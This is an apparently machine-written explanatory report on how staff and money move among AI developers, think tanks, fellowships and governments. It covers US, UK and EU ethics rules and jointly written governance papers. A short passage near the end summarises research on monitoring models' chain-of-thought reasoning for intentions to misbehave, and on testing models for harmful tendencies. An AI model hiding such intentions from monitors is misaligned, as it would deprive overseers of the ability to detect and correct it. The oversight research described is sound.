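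Access to the administration in power can't explain all the hiring. In 2025 Anthropic hired several former Biden officials, which annoyed people working on AI in the Trump administration, according to The Information. The company then decided to hire a Republican, but changed its mind and promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration. A company that wanted only access to Trump's White House would be unlikely to do this. Anthropic may have wanted the officials' expertise, or contacts in a future Democratic administration. Its appointments of Liddell and Huang in 2026 fit the access explanation better.

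Companies can also buy access by lobbying, without hiring former officials. According to the Revolving Door Project, Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and another $1.54 million on outside lobbying firms, while OpenAI spent $2.22 million and another $660,000 on outside firms. But a former official on staff can tell the company, before anyone starts lobbying, what the government is likely to accept. City AM similarly argues that Sunak and Booth-Smith's knowledge of how Whitehall works is valuable while governments are still writing the rules.

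A ban on lobbying limits the access a company gains by hiring a former official, but it doesn't stop the official from advising colleagues at the company.

### American rules on leaving

Section 207 of Title 18 of the US Code, the main federal criminal code, covers former employees of the executive branch, including political appointees. It restricts contacts with federal officials that are meant to influence them on someone else's behalf. The main limits are:

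- **Permanent:** a former employee may not make such contacts about a "particular matter involving specific parties", such as a contract or an investigation, after working on it personally and substantially.
- **Two years:** the same ban applies to matters that were under the person's official responsibility in the last year of service, even if someone else did the work.
- **One year:** a "senior" official, roughly someone with basic pay of just under $200,000 or more, may not contact the old agency to seek official action on any subject.
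- **Two years for the most senior:** cabinet secretaries and top White House aides may not contact their old department or senior political appointees anywhere in the executive branch.

Much of this does not apply to people who draft policy. The AI Action Plan and the diffusion rule applied to whole industries or countries rather than to named parties, so the permanent ban does not cover them. If Ball earned enough for the one-year limit to apply, it ran out in August 2026, about a month after he was due to start at OpenAI. He had spent most of that year at a think tank. If Huang and Lind count as senior, they cannot lobby the White House until 2027, but they can still help write the proposals that their colleagues take there.

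Section 207 largely does not cover advice given inside a company. OpenAI said that Driscoll would help its teams understand what national security institutions need, which he can do without contacting the Defense Department. As a former army secretary, he may not lobby the department on OpenAI's behalf for a year. A separate defence law from 2017 bars the department's highest-ranking former officials from lobbying it for two years and also covers some behind-the-scenes work.

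The one-year limit does not apply to a former official who contacts the government as an employee of an accredited university. Someone who leaves the White House for CSET, which is part of Georgetown, could therefore call former colleagues about general policy the next day, while someone who leaves for the Foundation for American Innovation could not. Officials also leave for think tanks that take government contracts, as Jason Matheny did when he moved to RAND. Contact with an old agency can have commercial value for these think tanks.

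The government publishes no general list of where former officials go or of the ethics advice they receive, so journalists and groups such as the Revolving Door Project compile their own lists from company announcements and online profiles. Political appointees under Biden signed an ethics pledge that lengthened some post-employment restrictions, but Trump revoked the order behind it on his first day back in office.

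### Kelly's move under the American rules

The agreement between the institute and Anthropic named a company and set terms for access to its models, so it is very likely a particular matter involving specific parties. Kelly worked on it personally. She is therefore permanently barred from contacting the government on Anthropic's behalf to influence how it applies that agreement. Whether the ban would cover a later agreement between the two would depend on how similar the facts and terms were.

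The institute's tests of particular Anthropic models could count as separate matters. If she took a substantial part in a test, she could not lobby for Anthropic about it. If the test was only under her responsibility during her last year, the ban would have lasted until February 2027.

Her pay probably made her a senior official, which would have barred her from asking her old agency for anything on Anthropic's behalf until February 2026, even on subjects she had never worked on. She could advise Anthropic from her first day there on how the institute made decisions, as long as she did not reveal confidential information. That included anything OpenAI had told the institute in confidence, which she would probably still remember.

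Section 208 applies while a person is still in government, so it matters more for the weeks before Kelly left. Under it, officials commit a crime if they take part in matters that affect the finances of a company with which they are negotiating a job. If Kelly discussed a job with Anthropic before 5 February, she had to stay out of the institute's dealings with the company once those talks began. Senior officials must also tell their ethics office within three days of starting such negotiations. Agencies do not routinely publish those notices, so outsiders usually can't check when talks began. The one-month gap between Kelly's jobs is not evidence that she broke any rule, since she left soon after a change of president, when many appointees were looking for work.

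### Shares held by people who enter government

Section 208 also bars officials from taking part in matters that would directly and predictably affect the value of their own investments or those of their spouses and minor children. Unlike the permanent ban in section 207, this rule can apply to policy aimed at a single industry. An official who owns Anthropic shares might therefore have to stay out of decisions about standards for frontier models as well as tests of Anthropic's models.

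New officials who hold company shares can sell them, keep them and stay out of the relevant decisions, or ask for a waiver. Selling can create a large tax bill, so the Office of Government Ethics can issue a certificate that lets an official postpone the tax by moving the money into government bonds or diversified funds. Ethics rules exempt small holdings in listed companies, up to $15,000 for matters involving a particular company. The exemption does not cover shares in private companies, which are also harder to sell because the company usually controls who can buy them and when.

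Before heading the US centre for a few days, Collin Burns had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. The centre tests Anthropic's models, so a director who kept shares in the company could hardly have done the job. Selling the shares would not have removed every restriction, because federal ethics rules normally bar new officials from matters involving a former employer for a year after they leave it. The agency can authorise an exception if the government's need for the person outweighs the concern about impartiality.

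Waivers allow an official to work on a subject despite a financial interest in it. To grant one, the appointing official must judge that the person's remaining interest is too small to be likely to affect their work. In 2025 the White House gave waivers to David Sacks, the venture capitalist who led its work on AI and cryptocurrency, after he sold many but not all of his related investments. The public can ask to see senior officials' financial disclosures, which give the value of each asset only as a range. Less senior staff file confidential reports.

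These rules do not cover donors to think tanks. Dustin Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner. Federal ethics law did not require him to.

### British rules

The UK's Business Appointment Rules apply to former ministers, civil servants and special advisers (political appointees) for up to two years after they leave. Ministers and the most senior officials must seek advice before accepting an outside job. Less senior civil servants need to apply only in certain circumstances, for example if they dealt with the new employer or had access to its competitors' commercial secrets.

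The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments handled the most senior cases until the government closed it on 13 October 2025. Former ministers now apply to the prime minister's Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, and the most senior civil servants and special advisers apply to the Civil Service Commission. Departments decide the remaining cases. The usual conditions are a waiting period and bans on lobbying the government and using confidential information.

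The advisory committee imposed two-year lobbying bans on Sunak and Booth-Smith, according to City AM. The bans ran from the day they left office. Sunak stopped being prime minister in July 2024, and the committee published its advice on his posts at Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025, so the ban covered about nine months of his work for them and ended in July 2026. While he remains an MP, House of Commons rules still forbid him to lobby for a company that pays him. Osborne had been out of government for more than nine years when he joined OpenAI, so the appointment rules did not apply to him.

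Breaking the rules is not a crime. Under the government's 2025 changes, former ministers who seriously breach them can be asked to repay their severance money, but a well-paid job at an AI company could easily be worth more. The bodies that advise ministers and top officials publish their advice once the person takes up or announces the job. Departments publish summaries for other senior civil servants but not for the grades below. Many of AISI's researchers are probably in those lower grades, so one of them could join a company with the department's approval and never appear on a public list.

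When they join, civil servants must declare any investments that their work could affect and follow their department's instructions about them. This can mean selling an investment, as Ian Hogarth did with his stake in Anthropic. The same duty applies to Henry de Zoete's start-up investments, although the public may not see a full list of what is declared.

### EU rules

Article 16 of the EU's Staff Regulations requires people who leave the European Commission or another EU institution to tell their old institution about any job they intend to take in the next two years. If the job relates to their last three years of work and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests, the institution can forbid it or set conditions. If the institution doesn't reply within 30 working days, the job counts as approved. The power to forbid a job is stronger than anything in section 207.

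Senior officials, in practice directors and above, also face a 12-month ban on lobbying their former colleagues about matters they were responsible for. The Commission must publish an annual list of the senior cases it has assessed. Lucilla Sioli, who heads the AI Office, would probably appear on it if she left for a company. A specialist from the safety unit would not normally be listed but would still have to report a new job, because similar duties extend to temporary and contract staff.

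The regulations also require recruits to disclose conflicts of interest before they start, and bar staff from keeping investments in companies under the institution's authority if these could impair their independence. Shares in a frontier developer would be an obvious problem for someone at the AI Office.

Article 16 did not apply to the outside experts who wrote the code of practice. Rajkumar, one of the vice-chairs, therefore did not need the Commission's permission under that article to join Anthropic, whose models the code covers.

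## How do think tanks, fellowships and funders supply both companies and government?

Many newcomers to AI governance start in a training programme run by a non-profit. These programmes send people to frontier developers, think tanks and government bodies, but ethics rules for officials do not cover the non-profits that run them. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has funded several of the programmes. Its main donor was also an early investor in Anthropic, so critics object to the funder's role in training people who advise lawmakers.

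### The route into the field

Newcomers often start with a part-time course. GovAI's course on US policy takes five hours a week for 12 weeks and is free to people who already work in government or at think tanks. The next step is a three-month fellowship, in which participants complete a supervised project and meet people in the field. Some then spend a year at GovAI as Research Scholars, choosing their own work, and a few get two-year contracts as Research Fellows. GovAI advertises each stage separately, so people can skip a stage or take a job elsewhere after any of them.

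Lennart Heim went through most of these stages. He joined GovAI as a winter fellow with little experience, became a Research Scholar and then a staff researcher, and left to lead technical governance work at RAND. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), he became a leading figure in the field in two years. John Halstead stayed at GovAI, which offered him a longer-term post in 2025 after his time as a scholar. By November 2026 he was its director of research.

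The fellowship grew from 12 people in 2022 to 24 in 2023 and 36 in 2024. For 2025, GovAI's director counted 74 full-time fellows, while the main text of the same annual report gives 81, possibly because it includes part-timers. The research team grew from 11 to 17 over that year.

Applications to GovAI have grown much faster than places. It received 670 in 2023 and 9,700 in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), and 18,000 in 2025. It therefore accepted about one applicant in 28 in 2023 and about one in 220 in 2025, although some people may have applied more than once. GovAI's selection staff thus have real influence over who gets an early start in the field.

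GovAI's annual reports name some of the places where fellows went next:

| Annual report | Government | Think tanks and other non-profits | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | RAND, AI Now Institute | Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| 2024 | UK technology department, EU AI Office, US Commerce Department | RAND, Future of Life Institute, French Center for AI Safety | Google DeepMind, Frontier Model Forum |
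| 2025 | AISI | Foundation for American Innovation, Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Safe AI Forum | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Frontier Model Forum |

The Frontier Model Forum is the developers' industry body. Research Scholars have gone to a similar mix of employers, including the EU AI Office and Google DeepMind in 2024 and AISI and Microsoft in 2025. The reports don't give the number of people each employer hired, so one fellow at Anthropic would look the same in this table as ten at AISI.

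GovAI reports that about 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. The rest are mostly studying, in temporary posts or working in other fields, in which GovAI includes technical AI safety. This figure is more useful than a list of impressive employers because it accounts for people who did not end up in the field. It still doesn't show what the fellowship achieved, because someone who beats 200 other applicants might well have found a job in AI governance without it.

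In GovAI's 2024 survey of former fellows, the average respondent thought that the fellowship had sped up their career by a year and would increase their impact by 50%. Respondents had to guess how their careers would have gone without the fellowship, and those who benefited were probably more likely to reply.

### What government and companies get from GovAI

AISI hires people who have finished the fellowship and also works with current fellows. GovAI's UK programme has an "applied track" for people who want to work in areas such as operations, communications or policy engagement. Partner organisations, which have included AISI, Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, propose the projects. AISI can therefore get three months' work from someone it may later want to hire, and the fellow learns how AISI operates before applying for a job there.

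Coefficient Giving and Longview both fund GovAI, so fellows may work on projects for the organisations that help pay for their training. This is a closer relationship than a grant alone creates, but it isn't necessarily improper, since a project might consist of organising a conference.

GovAI seconded staff to both AISI and the technology department in 2024. That November, GovAI and AISI held a conference on safety frameworks, where about 100 people from companies, universities and civil society discussed 51 papers. GovAI was also commenting on some companies' draft frameworks. Its researchers could therefore tell officials what companies found difficult and tell companies what officials were likely to expect, without anyone changing jobs.

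Some former participants have started organisations that sell to developers. GovAI gives the example of Trajectory Labs, which builds safety tests and training environments for frontier AI companies. GovAI now offers a one-year salaried post for people who want to start something similar, with $150,000 in initial funding from its partner funders.

### Other programmes

ERA, which runs a fellowship in Cambridge, England, has supported more than 200 people. Its *Alumni outcomes* page names 27 of them, including four at GovAI, three at AISI, two each at RAND and LawAI, and one each at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and Coefficient Giving. None of the 27 is listed at a frontier developer. ERA chose them because they work on risks from frontier AI at organisations it considers impactful, so the list cannot show what share of all fellows joined a company or left the field.

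The list is also out of date. It gives Claire Dennis's affiliation as GovAI, but a profile on the same page lists her at Microsoft, which is a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum. She moved from ERA to GovAI, where she spent a year before joining Microsoft. Someone who looked only at her last move would credit GovAI with supplying Microsoft and miss ERA.

IAPS runs a three-month policy fellowship, and RAND takes on fellows to study technology and security. In Brussels, the Talos Fellowship combines part-time training with a paid placement of several months, usually at a think tank. Fellows gain experience at organisations that advise governments, and some later move into government.

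The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American non-profit, pays fellows to work for one or two years in congressional offices, federal agencies or think tanks. Fellows first take about ten weeks of part-time training, then look for a host, and both sides must agree to the placement. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year and junior ones $70,000, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said he did not want to pay so much that he attracted people who would later refuse a government salary.

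Zwetsloot was a contractor at OpenAI for a few months, then helped to launch CSET, a think tank at Georgetown, where he studied the AI workforce. He found that people with technical knowledge were risky to hire because they had no policy experience, and he created Horizon to address this problem.

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, says in its donor recommendation *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that Horizon has placed more than 50 fellows and that everyone who had finished the fellowship was still working in policy or public service. That is less surprising given that few had had time to leave, and Founders Pledge acknowledged that it was too early to judge the effect on fellows' careers. It based its assessment partly on interviews with several fellows.

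Nine of Horizon's placements in congressional offices were with Republicans and six with Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Other fellows went to the White House, the Defense and Commerce Departments, RAND and the conservative Heritage Foundation. Horizon therefore supplies staff to both parties, although those fellows could still share views on AI.

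TechCongress, another non-profit, places technologists in Congress for a year. It had 16 new fellows in January 2026 (TechCongress, 2026). Horizon fellows came to the launch event, so people from the two programmes had a chance to meet. The previous year's group included a data scientist who had worked at Google and then at a medical AI start-up (TechCongress, *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows*). She joined the staff of a Senate committee to work on cybersecurity.

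The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in government for decades. In 2023 it added a "rapid response cohort" of six AI fellows in Senate offices, with substantial support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia, so these companies were helping to pay for staff in the institution that might regulate them. Having the AAAS as an intermediary could limit the companies' influence, but a senator's office would still know that AI companies had helped to pay for an expert it received for free.

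By 2025 the AAAS had renamed the programme the Legislative Branch Cohort in AI, according to Vanderbilt (2025). The AAAS was also starting a separate fellowship that places scientists in non-profits, think tanks and private companies.

### The dispute over Horizon's fellows

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico investigation from October 2023 (Bordelon, 2023), reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led work on AI legislation for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

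A fourth fellow worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal and had come straight from OpenAI. Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley had just proposed requiring companies to have a licence to develop advanced AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already urged Congress to introduce licensing. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was working on the senators' plan, but said Blumenthal made his own decisions and put consumers before industry.

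Another early fellow went from Nvidia to Heinrich's office, where he worked on technology and energy and supported the Senate's AI caucus, according to Open Philanthropy. The Chronicle of Philanthropy asked Zwetsloot whether such moves gave big AI companies undue influence. He replied that former employees do not necessarily support their old companies and that some are quite critical of them.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. He called Horizon's arrangement a conflict of interest. Fortune (2023) traced the arrangement to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, but that law mainly covers postings to federal agencies. Senators' offices take externally funded fellows under the Senate's own ethics rules, so changing the act would probably not have resolved Stretton's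 objection.

Zwetsloot said Horizon did not pursue policy goals, send fellows to particular offices or select people for their belief in long-term risks from AI. He said it was independent of Open Philanthropy but did not answer when Politico asked how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said his organisation had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even before Horizon became a separate legal entity.

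Bordelon found an August 2022 document that weakens the claim about selection. In it, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology, but that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Selecting for interest in a subject is different from selecting for opinions about it, but it still makes some opinions more common, because people who think catastrophic risk is science fiction are unlikely to apply.

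Critics such as Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that Congress would neglect existing harms, such as bias and misinformation. They also feared that licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic, because few other companies could meet the requirements. Levine argued that rules for frontier models would instead help smaller competitors, because only companies with vast resources would bear the costs.

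Both could be right about different companies. A start-up that builds small models would gain if the rules applied only to its largest rivals, while one that wanted to train a frontier model would face a new obstacle. The developers also disagreed about licensing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it looked "like picking winners", while Altman supported it.

Politico established who paid the fellows and where they worked, but did not show that any of them changed a bill. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and Heinrich's said its fellow worked under senior staff.

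The Washington Examiner later found more direct evidence of what fellows do. Horizon's profiles describe one fellow "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another researching such controls at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Both received offers to stay in government. Limits on chip sales to China are popular among people worried about catastrophic risk, but also among national security hawks, who would support them without Horizon's encouragement. A person close to the institute told the newspaper that some fellows were sceptical of these controls.

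### Moves between think tanks and developers

Allan Dafoe, who founded the think tank GovAI, left for Google DeepMind in 2021 but sat on GovAI's advisory board for about three years. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at GovAI's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, also sat on the board for about three years. GovAI was therefore being advised by employees of a frontier developer and a
 funder while it wrote about how to regulate developers. Both left the advisory board in 2024, when GovAI became legally independent and set up a formal board of directors.

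Anthropic has hired from GovAI's management as well as its training programmes. Anne le Roux, who helped set up GovAI after it left Oxford University, became chief of staff to Anthropic's president in early 2023. Emma Bluemke, who built up the fellowship from a group of four, joined about a year later to develop new programmes. A count of researchers would not include either move.

Policy researchers Miles Brundage and Cullen O'Keefe both left OpenAI in 2024. Brundage left in October, saying he wanted to be more independent and freer to publish, and later founded a non-profit that promotes outside audits of frontier developers. O'Keefe is now director of research at LawAI and a GovAI affiliate.

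Holden Karnofsky, a founder and former chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy, joined the AI developer Anthropic in January 2025 to work on safety. He was already married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and had shared a home with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. A record of employers would not have shown his connection to the company until he took the job.

Many people hold posts at more than one of these organisations. GovAI lists Heim as an adjunct fellow while he works at RAND. GovAI's affiliates include Eric Drexler of RAND Europe, RAND consultant Richard Danzig, and Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute. Michael Aird, another affiliate, runs the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, one of GovAI's funders.

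Two of GovAI's four directors used to sit on OpenAI's board. Helen Toner, who is also interim head of CSET, and Tasha McCauley both voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and lost their seats when he returned. A network map would show their past seats as two links between the organizations, but these links don't indicate sympathy for OpenAI's management.

### The common funder

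Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, has supported most of the American and British think tanks discussed here and once gave OpenAI a large grant.

| Recipient | Reported support |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $30 million in 2017 |
| CSET | $55 million before its launch in 2019; $42 million in 2021 |
| Horizon | About $2.9 million in 2022; $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023 |
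| RAND | $5.5 million for AI and $10 million for biosecurity in 2023 |
| GovAI | Commitment in 2024 to cover most of its costs for two years |

Good Ventures is the couple's foundation and pays for many grants that Open Philanthropy recommends, so it is not an independent second backer. GovAI's annual reports do not give the size of the 2024 commitment, but it was probably several million dollars, since GovAI spent about $18 million over 2024 and 2025.

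Some recipients depend on this money more than others. In 2023 CSET got almost all its funding from Open Philanthropy. The two grants to RAND came to roughly 5% of its annual revenue, though they mattered far more to its work on AI. GovAI said in 2024 that it wanted more donors because it relied on a small number. Horizon's other supporters include the family fund of Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence software company Palantir.

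RAND said its rules prevent any funder from influencing its analysis, and CSET said it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations. Politico drew attention to Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher who said in April 2023 that he had shared a plan for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staff. RAND received its AI grant that same month. But the timing is weak evidence that the grant produced the plan, because a detailed proposal takes time to write and Alstott may have held these views for years. Open Philanthropy could also have funded RAND's work because people there already shared his views.

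Open Philanthropy's links to Anthropic made its grants more controversial. Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants for AI governance, was one of Anthropic's four board members, though he held no financial interest in the company. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, had discretion over how to spend both RAND grants, and in September 2023 he became one of the five trustees who help to choose Anthropic's directors. RAND said it had checked for conflicts and that he had no financial stake. Matheny left the trust within months, and Muehlhauser left the board in 2024.

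Moskovitz told Politico that any profit from Anthropic would go to his philanthropic work. He moved the stake to his charity in 2025, so the charity now stands to gain instead of him. If Anthropic's value rises, the charity may have more to give to think tanks that write about how governments should regulate the company. Those think tanks would have a financial reason to want Anthropic to do well, even if their staff never thought about it.

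### When shared money or training looks like contact

Two organisations can share a funder without anyone at one having spoken to anyone at the other. Linking every pair of organisations that have received money from Open Philanthropy would produce six links among CSET, RAND, GovAI and Horizon. Adding OpenAI, which received a grant in 2017, would produce four more, including one to Horizon, which did not exist until 2022.

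In this case, there is separate evidence of contact between each pair of the four non-profits. Matheny ran CSET before RAND, and Toner works for CSET while sitting on GovAI's board. Heim connects GovAI with RAND, where Horizon has also placed fellows. Zwetsloot came to Horizon from CSET and had written a paper with GovAI researchers in 2021. The six lines would be right, but the researcher would have drawn them without checking for contact. Applying the same method to Open Philanthropy's hundreds of other grants would link many groups that have never dealt with each other.

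Shared training causes a similar problem. If GovAI had 81 fellows in 2025, linking them all to each other gives 3,240 pairs. But GovAI ran three separate groups, in London from January, in London from July and in Washington from October. If the groups were equal in size, only 1,053 of those pairs trained together, and the other two-thirds might never have met.

Recording each fellow's group as well as the programme would remove most of these false links. It would also miss some real ones, because fellows from different groups can meet through alumni activities. GovAI held its first alumni reunion in 2025 and has since appointed someone whose job includes expanding its contact with former fellows. In its 2024 survey, former fellows said the people they met through GovAI had helped their careers a great deal.

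## Which governance papers have companies, think tanks and governments written together?

A joint paper is better evidence of contact than a shared funder, because its authors at least agreed to put their names to the same text. Between 2018 and 2024, staff of frontier developers, think tanks and universities co-wrote several of the best-known AI governance papers. The five discussed here had no government authors, but researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began co-writing such papers in late 2024.

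All the papers below are prominent, and some are here because their authors came from different kinds of organisation. They show that people at these organisations write together, but not how often. Measuring how often would require counting the joint papers among all papers on AI governance, including the many that few people read.

### Papers without government authors

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) surveys how people might use AI for cyber-attacks, drone attacks and propaganda, and recommends that policymakers work closely with technical researchers to prevent this. The paper grew out of a workshop in Oxford in 2017. Three of its 26 authors worked at OpenAI, including Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Seven were at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which then housed GovAI.

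Miles Brundage had moved from Oxford to OpenAI by the time he led *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020). The paper proposed ways for outsiders to check what developers claim about their systems, such as independent audits, rewards for finding flaws and shared records of incidents. Ten of the 59 authors were at OpenAI and five at Google, so developers' staff helped design checks on their own employers. They knew which checks were practical, but they also had an interest in limiting the burden on their companies.

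Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (May 2023) that developers should test models for dangerous abilities and for any tendency to use them harmfully, then use the results to decide whether to continue training or release the model. Ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. Co-authors Jade Leung, then at OpenAI, and Paul Christiano, then at a non-profit, later joined the UK and US institutes that run such tests.

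*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed safety standards for the most capable models, a duity to register and report to regulators, and ways to enforce the standards, possibly including licences. It credits three people with significant contributions that included writing: Markus Anderljung of GovAI, and Leung and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive had already asked Congress for licensing, which critics thought would protect his company, so readers had reason to want to know about OpenAI's part in the paper. However, the paper also says that self-regulation is unlikely to be enough, which a company that only wanted to avoid regulation would have little reason to support.

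*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains how governments could use advanced chips to monitor AI development, steer it towards beneficial uses or enforce limits on it. Chips suit this purpose because they are easier to detect, count and withhold than data or software, and few companies can make them. Five of the 19 authors worked at OpenAI and four at GovAI. The authors disagreed considerably about which of the policies they described would be desirable.

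### Papers with government authors

AISI and GovAI wrote *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) together, without any company. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The template sets out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk. It starts with that claim and identifies the easiest ways the model might help an attacker. It turns these into tasks for testing the model, then specifies how to run the tests and judge the results. It also has a place for "defeaters", reasons why the argument might fail.

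Four of the seven authors worked at AISI and three at GovAI. GovAI's staff could draw on the paper when advising companies on their safety frameworks. The authors noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already expressed interest in safety cases. In a co-authorship network, the paper would link AISI and GovAI to each other but not to the companies expected to use the template.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) has the widest mixture of authors. Its 41 authors included 11 people from Google DeepMind, six each from OpenAI and AISI, and five from Anthropic. Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The paper recommended that developers measure how well this reasoning reveals an intention to misbehave, publish the results, and consider them when training or releasing a model.

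AISI can't make companies follow this advice, so a paper signed by the companies' own researchers may be one of its better ways to change what they do. But such a paper can only contain advice that those researchers were willing to sign.

The table counts authors by the first employer listed on each paper.

| Paper | Date | Authors | Developers | Think tanks and other non-profits | Universities | Government | Other |
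| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* | Feb 2018 | 26 | 3 | 4 | 17 | 0 | 2 |
| *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* | Apr 2020 | 59 | 15 | 10 | 31 | 0 | 3 |
| *Model evaluation for extreme risks* | May 2023 | 21 | 13 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| *Frontier AI Regulation* | July 2023 | 24 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* | Feb 2024 | 19 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
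| *Safety case template for frontier AI* | Nov 2024 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| *Chain of Thought Monitorability* | July 2025 | 41 | 24 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 2 |

"Developers" here includes Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Cohere's research lab. "Other" covers the remaining technology companies, including the chipmaker Intel, and a law firm.

Some of these numbers depend heavily on how the table classifies people. It treats the Future of Humanity Institute as part of a university; treating it as a think tank would raise the think-tank count for 2018 from four to 11. Divya Siddarth counts as a university author in May 2023 and a think-tank author in July because she listed Oxford first on the May paper and only the Collective Intelligence Project on the July one.

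Second jobs also make it harder to count authors by employer. Gillian Hadfield listed OpenAI as an employer on *Frontier AI Regulation*, but after the University of Toronto. Yonadav Shavit listed Harvard, though according to a note he did the work as a contractor for OpenAI. If both are counted, the paper has nine authors from developers instead of seven.

### The authors who recur

These seven papers have 147 authors, counting identical names as one person, and 34 of them co-wrote more than one. Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge, co-wrote all five papers from 2018 to early 2024. Brundage, Anderljung, Allan Dafoe and Yoshua Bengio each co-wrote four of the seven.

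Changes in the table partly reflect the same people moving jobs. Three of the 13 developer authors on *Model evaluation for extreme risks* had signed earlier papers from the Future of Humanity Institute: Dafoe, Leung and Sebastian Farquhar. Jasmine Wang was at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, in 2020 and at AISI in 2025. Some apparently new co-operation between organisations may therefore be old colleagues continuing to work together.

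Seven people co-wrote both 2023 papers: Anderljung, Avin, Leung, Siddarth, Lewis Ho, Noam Kolt and Jess Whittlestone. Leung moved to the British government three months after the second paper came out. Anderljung was still at GovAI when he helped draft the EU's code of practice, and Avin still listed Cambridge as his employer in February 2024. The latest employers of Ho, Kolt, Siddarth and Whittlestone are less clear.

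Several other authors of the 2023 papers also recur, and more recent information exists for most of them.

| Author | Employer in 2023 | Latest known post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | AISI vice-chair and Hoover Institution fellow, autumn 2026 |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI | Own non-profit promoting audits of developers |
| Cullen O'Keefe | OpenAI | Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | AI Futures Project, July 2025 |
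| Allan Dafoe | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
| Mary Phuong | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind, July 2026 |
| Vijay Bolina | Google DeepMind | Prometheus, July 2026 |
| Sara Hooker | Cohere For AI | Adaption Labs, July 2026 |
| Ben Garfinkel | GovAI | GovAI |
| Yoshua Bengio | University of Montreal | University of Montreal, Mila and LawZero, February 2026 |

All four people who listed OpenAI as their first affiliation on the 2023 papers have since left the company. A network based on their employers in 2023 would link GovAI to OpenAI and show who worked together on the papers. One based on their later employers would link GovAI to the British government and other non-profits, and may be a better guide to whom GovAI's researchers could contact now.

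### Writers, advisers and reviewers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), involved companies and governments without making them authors. It summarises research on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI and makes no policy recommendations. Governments began the series after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park.

Bengio chaired the project and had final responsibility for the text. Two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24 worked under him. None of these 33 people listed a frontier developer as their employer. One worked at GovAI and another at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government body that funds research. Girish Sastry, who had led the paper on computing power while at OpenAI, was by then independent.

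The advisers came from governments and universities. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU and the United Nations, nominated members of an expert panel, which gave only technical feedback. The listed countries include Britain and China but not the United States. A separate group of 24 senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of machine learning, and Marietje Schaake, who had chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code. Nine AISI employees and five from Mila formed the secretariat, so the British government helped to run the project. It also owns the copyright, but the writers had full discretion over the content.

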